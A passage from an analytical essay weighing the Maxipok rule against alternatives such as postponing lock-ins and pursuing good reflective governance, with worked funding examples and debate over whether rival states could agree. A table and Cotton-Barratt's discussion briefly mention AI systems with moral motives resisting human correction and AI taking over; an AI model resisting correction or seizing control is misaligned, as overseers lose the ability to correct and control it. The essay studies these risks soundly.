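Postponing a permanent decision takes less knowledge than improving it. Someone can support a temporary ban on claiming resources beyond Earth without knowing how to divide them, as long as people are likely to choose better later. Suppose governments must choose between two sets of rules for space, and the wrong set would permanently lower the future's value by 2%. If they would choose wrongly 40% of the time today and 25% of the time in twenty years, waiting cuts the expected loss from 0.8% to 0.5%. But while they wait, one country might seize most of the resources, which would lower the future's value by 4%. If the chance of a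 seizure is above about 9%, they should decide now.

MacAskill collected more specific ideas in Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025). Governments could require AI systems to refuse to help with coups, and could buy military AI from several suppliers. Any new space law could make claims outside the solar system conditional on international agreement. An independent agency could rate AI models on how well they help users form correct beliefs. People could start work on any of these ideas now, so the list largely meets Cotton-Barratt's demand for guidance on what to do.

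The proposed alternatives don't show that people who tried them would do better than people who followed Maxipok. MacAskill expects that many of his ideas "will turn out to be misguided or even net-negative", and he thinks the most important next step is often further research. He also describes how several of the ideas could backfire.

| Action | Intended benefit | How it could backfire |
|---|---|---|
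| Slow AI development in general | More time before permanent decisions | A rival that speeds up could take the lead |
| Keep one country or coalition well ahead | Room to slow down at the crucial moment | A single dominant power could become autocratic |
| Give AI systems legal and economic rights | Better treatment of systems that may matter morally, and less reason for them to seize control | Too many rights too early could make loss of control more likely |
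| Train AI systems to want what is good | Better advice, and a better outcome if AI takes over | The systems might resist correction by humans |

Some of the ideas also conflict. MacAskill suggests slowing AI development down, but also speeding it up in democracies so that autocracies don't dominate. Two funders trying to avoid bad lock-ins could pay for opposite policies, just as two followers of Maxipok can.

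Suppose a typical grant under Maxipok is worth 1, a well-chosen grant to delay or improve a lock-in is worth 3, and a badly chosen one is worth −1. With these invented numbers, the reliability threshold is (1 + 1) / (3 + 1), or one half, so a funder would have to choose well more than half the time to do better than Maxipok.

Suppose only 40% of the proposals the funder receives are good. Choosing among them at random would be worth 0.4 × 3 − 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 per grant, so the funder should keep making its usual grants. But suppose its reviewers can screen the proposals first, and they approve 80% of the good ones and 40% of the bad ones. About 57% of the approved proposals are then good, and their average value is about 1.3. The funder should switch to approved proposals, provided the reviews don't use up too much of the gain.

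Nobody knows whether reviewers are this accurate about the far future, but a funder could partially check by asking pairs of them whether each proposal would help or harm. If two reviewers are each right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, they should agree on 68% of proposals. If reviewers agree on only half, they are probably doing little better than guessing. High agreement would be less informative, since the reviewers might be making the same mistakes.

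Some newer proposals would at least give their users feedback on their immediate aims. Forethought's *Concrete projects to prepare for superintelligence* (March 2026) lists projects roughly in order of how much they excite its authors. The first is an independent organization that would test the character of AI systems, including their honesty and whether they refuse the right requests, and hold developers to their own published standards. Its staff could learn within months whether developers fix the faults it finds, but would still have to guess how much this improves the long-term future.

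### Good reflective governance

The second aim Cotton-Barratt wanted to add to Maxipok is *good reflective governance*, his term for a future in the hands of people or institutions that reason well enough, from a good enough starting point, to eventually work out what is best and do it. He expects this state to last once people reach it, because those who make good decisions would take care to hand the future to others who decide equally well.

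He distinguishes two limits on what people can foresee. The *planning horizon*, usually less than twenty years away, is how far ahead they can prepare for specific events. The *foresight horizon*, perhaps a thousand years away or much less, is the point after which they can hardly predict the effects of their actions. He wants people to avoid existential catastrophe until the foresight horizon and to reach good reflective governance before it, but he thinks it would generally be premature to rush to such governance within the planning horizon.

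His reason is that nobody yet knows what good reflective governance requires. A dictator, or a thoughtful AI that cared only about making paperclips, might reflect carefully for centuries and still overlook something valuable, and neither would give up control. Cotton-Barratt worries more about leaving out something essential at the start than about including too much, since a good process can usually discard what it doesn't need. He therefore warns against committing to any particular version now.

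In the meantime, his followers would encourage truth-seeking, cooperation and sincerity, build tools that support them, and study what good reflective governance might look like. Most mistakes here would be fairly harmless. A failed project to improve public debate mainly wastes money, so a funder could tolerate many more mistakes than it could with a plan to keep one country ahead in AI. But it would be hard to decide what to refuse. Schools, newspapers, philosophy departments and courts all help people reason or cooperate, and a funder that accepted every such applicant would run out of money without having set any priorities.

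The advice to wait also depends on having time. Cotton-Barratt acknowledges that both horizons could come much closer if technological change speeds up. If AGI made permanent institutions possible within five years, governments would have to make some of these choices inside the planning horizon, before anyone understood what a good process requires. They could still follow the spirit of his advice by writing expiry dates into any institutions they set up.

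His companion post, *AI strategy given the need for good reflection*, is more specific. It prioritizes AI systems that could negotiate on people's behalf, perhaps over minor matters at first, and systems that could identify wise actions or make progress in philosophy. A third priority is highly truthful AI, which could act as a witness without revealing confidential information. Personal assistants come last, partly because companies will invest in them anyway. Funders can rule out projects on that basis.

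For example, a trustworthy AI might inspect a developer's computers and report only whether the developer was training a forbidden model. Rivals who agreed to pause would then be more likely to catch each other cheating, which would also help prevent existential catastrophe. A follower of Maxipok could fund this project without accepting the second aim.

A riskier idea in the post is to align AI systems with what is good instead of with what humans want. Cotton-Barratt suspects that the ability to reflect on morality is simpler than the full range of human values, so it might be easier to build in. But he finds this scary because it "might not fail gracefully". A milder version would give AI systems a moral education as a backup, while developers still designed them to accept human control. If humans lost control anyway, the systems might work out the right thing to do.

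He admits that nobody knows how to do this, that it would probably increase the resources needed for safety, and that moral motives could make the systems less willing to accept correction. After thinking about it for a couple of years, he was still unsure whether it was a good idea. A wrong choice could make an AI takeover more likely, so the case for studying the idea is much stronger than the case for building it into powerful systems.

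### Could rival states agree?

A commenter on MacAskill and Assadi's forum summary thought that Maxipok is easier to coordinate around because it doesn't seem to commit anyone to a particular future. In the commenter's view, rival powers such as the United States, Russia and China could perhaps agree to avoid destroying the world, but they would find it much harder to agree on which values to lock in, or even on how to decide. The commenter feared that abandoning Maxipok would lead towards "pivotal acts", in which one group takes drastic steps to settle the outcome for everyone.

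Sharmake, another forum user, made a similar objection in a different discussion. Sharmake argued that people's ideas of a good future vary too much for "making the future go well" to be a common measure, but that people agree more about what they want to avoid. Sharmake also expects the disagreement to grow if AI goes well, because people now mostly want the same scarce things, and their moral differences will matter more once those things are abundant.

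A reader of Forethought's *What projects today could most improve a post-AGI world?* was more hopeful. The reader argued that peace, democracy and good governance all seem important to people who want to improve the long-term future, and are close to what most people already think is good. Sharmake thought the reader was probably right about peace, but that an autocratic government is unlikely to sign a treaty whose purpose is to spread democracy.

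The objection holds for extinction, but Maxipok also covers permanent, dismally flawed societies, which Bostrom counted as existential catastrophes. Governments disagree about which societies those are, and a permanent world order led by one government might look like a catastrophe to another. Governments can therefore more easily agree on preventing extinction than on the whole of Maxipok.

Rivals can also agree to postpone a decision without agreeing on what to decide. MacAskill's example is Intelsat, which built the first global communications satellite network. Its members founded it under interim agreements, began negotiating permanent ones after five years, and brought those into force four years later. He reports that the temporary terms helped bring in countries other than the United States. But control of advanced AI would be worth much more than satellites were, and a country that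 gained a decisive lead during the interim period might refuse to negotiate permanent terms.

MacAskill thinks the leaders of both the United States and China would want to avoid extremely fast change, since an economy that doubled every six months could threaten their positions. He adds that a country should prefer 80% of an enormous gain to an 80% chance of all of it and a 20% chance of nothing. These are reasons for rivals to bargain even if they disagree about morality. Each side still needs a way to check that the other is keeping its promises, and MacAskill expects laws against rapid improvements in software to be hard to enforce.

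Many of the proposals don't need rivals to agree. An organization can test the character of AI systems, and a philanthropist can pay for research on voting methods, without asking any government. The objection matters most for treaties and limits on AI development, where Maxipok's followers also need other countries to cooperate.

### Moral error and AI priorities

The case for broadening AI work beyond extinction rests on the risk of moral error as well as on treaties and space. In *Mitigating Extinction Risk Isn't The Only Reason to Work on AI*, a guest post for the careers organization 80,000 Hours, Bentham's Bulldog (2026) argues that people should worry more about this risk. According to the post, nearly every past society committed atrocities, often without recognizing them as wrong, and it would be suspicious if atrocities had ended thirty years ago. Farms now keep tens of billions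 of animals in conditions that people would call torture if the victims were human. A civilization spread across space could treat vast numbers of digital minds just as badly.

Better AI advice might not prevent this. Bentham's Bulldog points out that people often ignore moral conclusions even when they accept them. He doubts that world leaders would follow an AI adviser that recommended something strange, such as filling the universe with happy digital minds. The post therefore recommends work on collective decision-making, on the moral character of AI systems, and on whether those systems are conscious.

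This is a good argument against working only on extinction, but not against Maxipok. Bentham's Bulldog fears permanent errors that would lose most of the future's potential value, and Maxipok already covers those. A funder that has so far supported only extinction work could follow both the post's advice and Maxipok.

If nearly every society has been blind to its own worst acts, funders who set out to correct the future's values are probably blind to something too. So they have more reason to help people notice mistakes than to promote their own moral conclusions.

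Some people doubt whether anyone can influence these outcomes. In April 2026, Tremlett (2026) invited readers of the Effective Altruism Forum to put questions to Moorhouse in *Better Futures Highlight Week*. In the resulting *Better Futures Discussion Thread*, Moorhouse faced doubts about whether people have much chance of getting into a position to influence such decisions, and whether actions today could have effects for millions of years. The first doubt applies less to preventing accidents at AI companies, where staff are already in a position to act.

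In *Introducing Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) claims that work on making the future flourish is "in the same ballpark of priority" as work on survival. He thinks flourishing is the larger and more neglected problem, but concedes that it is probably harder to make progress on.

One forum user has quantified the choice, estimating a 75% chance that AI does not take over and, if it doesn't, a 20% chance that the future goes extremely well. If nearly all value lies in the extremely good futures, the aim is to raise the product of the two figures, currently 15%. Raising the first figure by one percentage point adds 0.2 points to the product, while raising the second by one adds 0.75. But if a takeover were 90% likely, raising the second figure by one point would add only 0.1, so preventing a takeover would be the better aim.

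These figures compare percentage points and leave out the money needed to gain them. If raising the second figure by a point takes four times as much money as raising the first, preventing a takeover is slightly better even on the user's estimates. The user thinks the second figure is fairly easy to change and MacAskill thinks it is probably harder, but neither view is based on a record of results.

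### Maxipok with exceptions

A funder could also keep Maxipok as its default and list exceptions. The clearest candidate is any proposal that would make a large institution or a distribution of power permanent. Strong World Government is one example, which the funder could recognize beforehand without estimating its effects over millions of years. The funder would then estimate both its trajectory impact and its existential impact before deciding.

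Suppose the funder makes 200 decisions. In 198 of them, following Maxipok is worth 1 unit each. In the other two, the safest option does permanent damage worth −100 units each. Following Maxipok every time gives a total of −2. Now suppose staff choose 20 decisions to review, and stop only one of the two harmful ones. Each review subtracts 1 unit, so the total rises to 198 − 20 − 100 = 78.

This exception is safer than the AI company's exception for suspected false alarms because it adds a check instead of removing one. But if the staff also blocked a badly needed safeguard worth 80 units, they would lose the whole gain.

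The closer look could lead to a modified plan rather than a simple yes or no. The governments in the original case could create the world government with an expiry date, by which time they hope to have other defences against bioweapons. If the expiry clause worked, the permanent loss would be close to zero. If it failed, the loss would still be 5%. Forming the government would therefore be worthwhile if the clause had more than an 80% chance of working, because the expected loss would be smaller than the 1% extinction risk that the government removed. That reliability would be hard to achieve, because a government with greater control over its citizens would have to obey the clause.

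A default with this exception protects funders from some harmful choices but doesn't lead them to better projects that leave existential risk unchanged. Funders could add a second exception for a specific project that independent reviewers judge to be clearly better than the usual grants. A slightly higher estimate wouldn't be enough, because the projects that look best tend to be overestimated (the optimizer's curse), and a funder that made an exception for every slightly higher estimate would no longer have a default.

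### Dividing the money

A funder could spend part of its budget under Maxipok and part under a rival rule. Even a risk-neutral funder can gain from splitting its budget if each aim has a few excellent projects and many weaker ones, because returns then fall as spending on that aim grows.

Suppose the value achieved for each aim rises with the square root of the money spent on it, so quadrupling the money doubles the value. Suppose also that work on lock-in achieves half as much as work on existential risk for the same amount of money.

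| Spent on existential risk | Spent on lock-in | Total value |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 10.0 |
| 80 | 20 | 11.2 |
| 50 | 50 | 10.6 |
| 0 | 100 | 5.0 |

The best division is 80 to 20, even though work on lock-in is only half as productive. An equal split also beats spending everything on existential risk, so the funder could get the proportions quite wrong and still gain from dividing the money.

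These figures treat the funder as the only one in the field. If others already spend 9,900 on existential risk and 100 on lock-in, the funder's 100 units would add about 0.5 if spent on existential risk and about 2.1 if spent on lock-in. It should then put all its money into lock-in and leave most of the work on existential risk to the other funders. The division that matters is that of the field as a whole, and a single funder need not copy it in its own budget.

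The funder may be unsure how productive work on lock-in is. If it is equally likely to match work on existential risk or to achieve nothing, it is half as productive on average, and the divisions in the table keep the same expected values. But if it is equally likely to do as much good as work on existential risk or an equal amount of harm, its expected value is zero. The funder should then pay only to find out whether it does good or harm, and no more than that information is worth.
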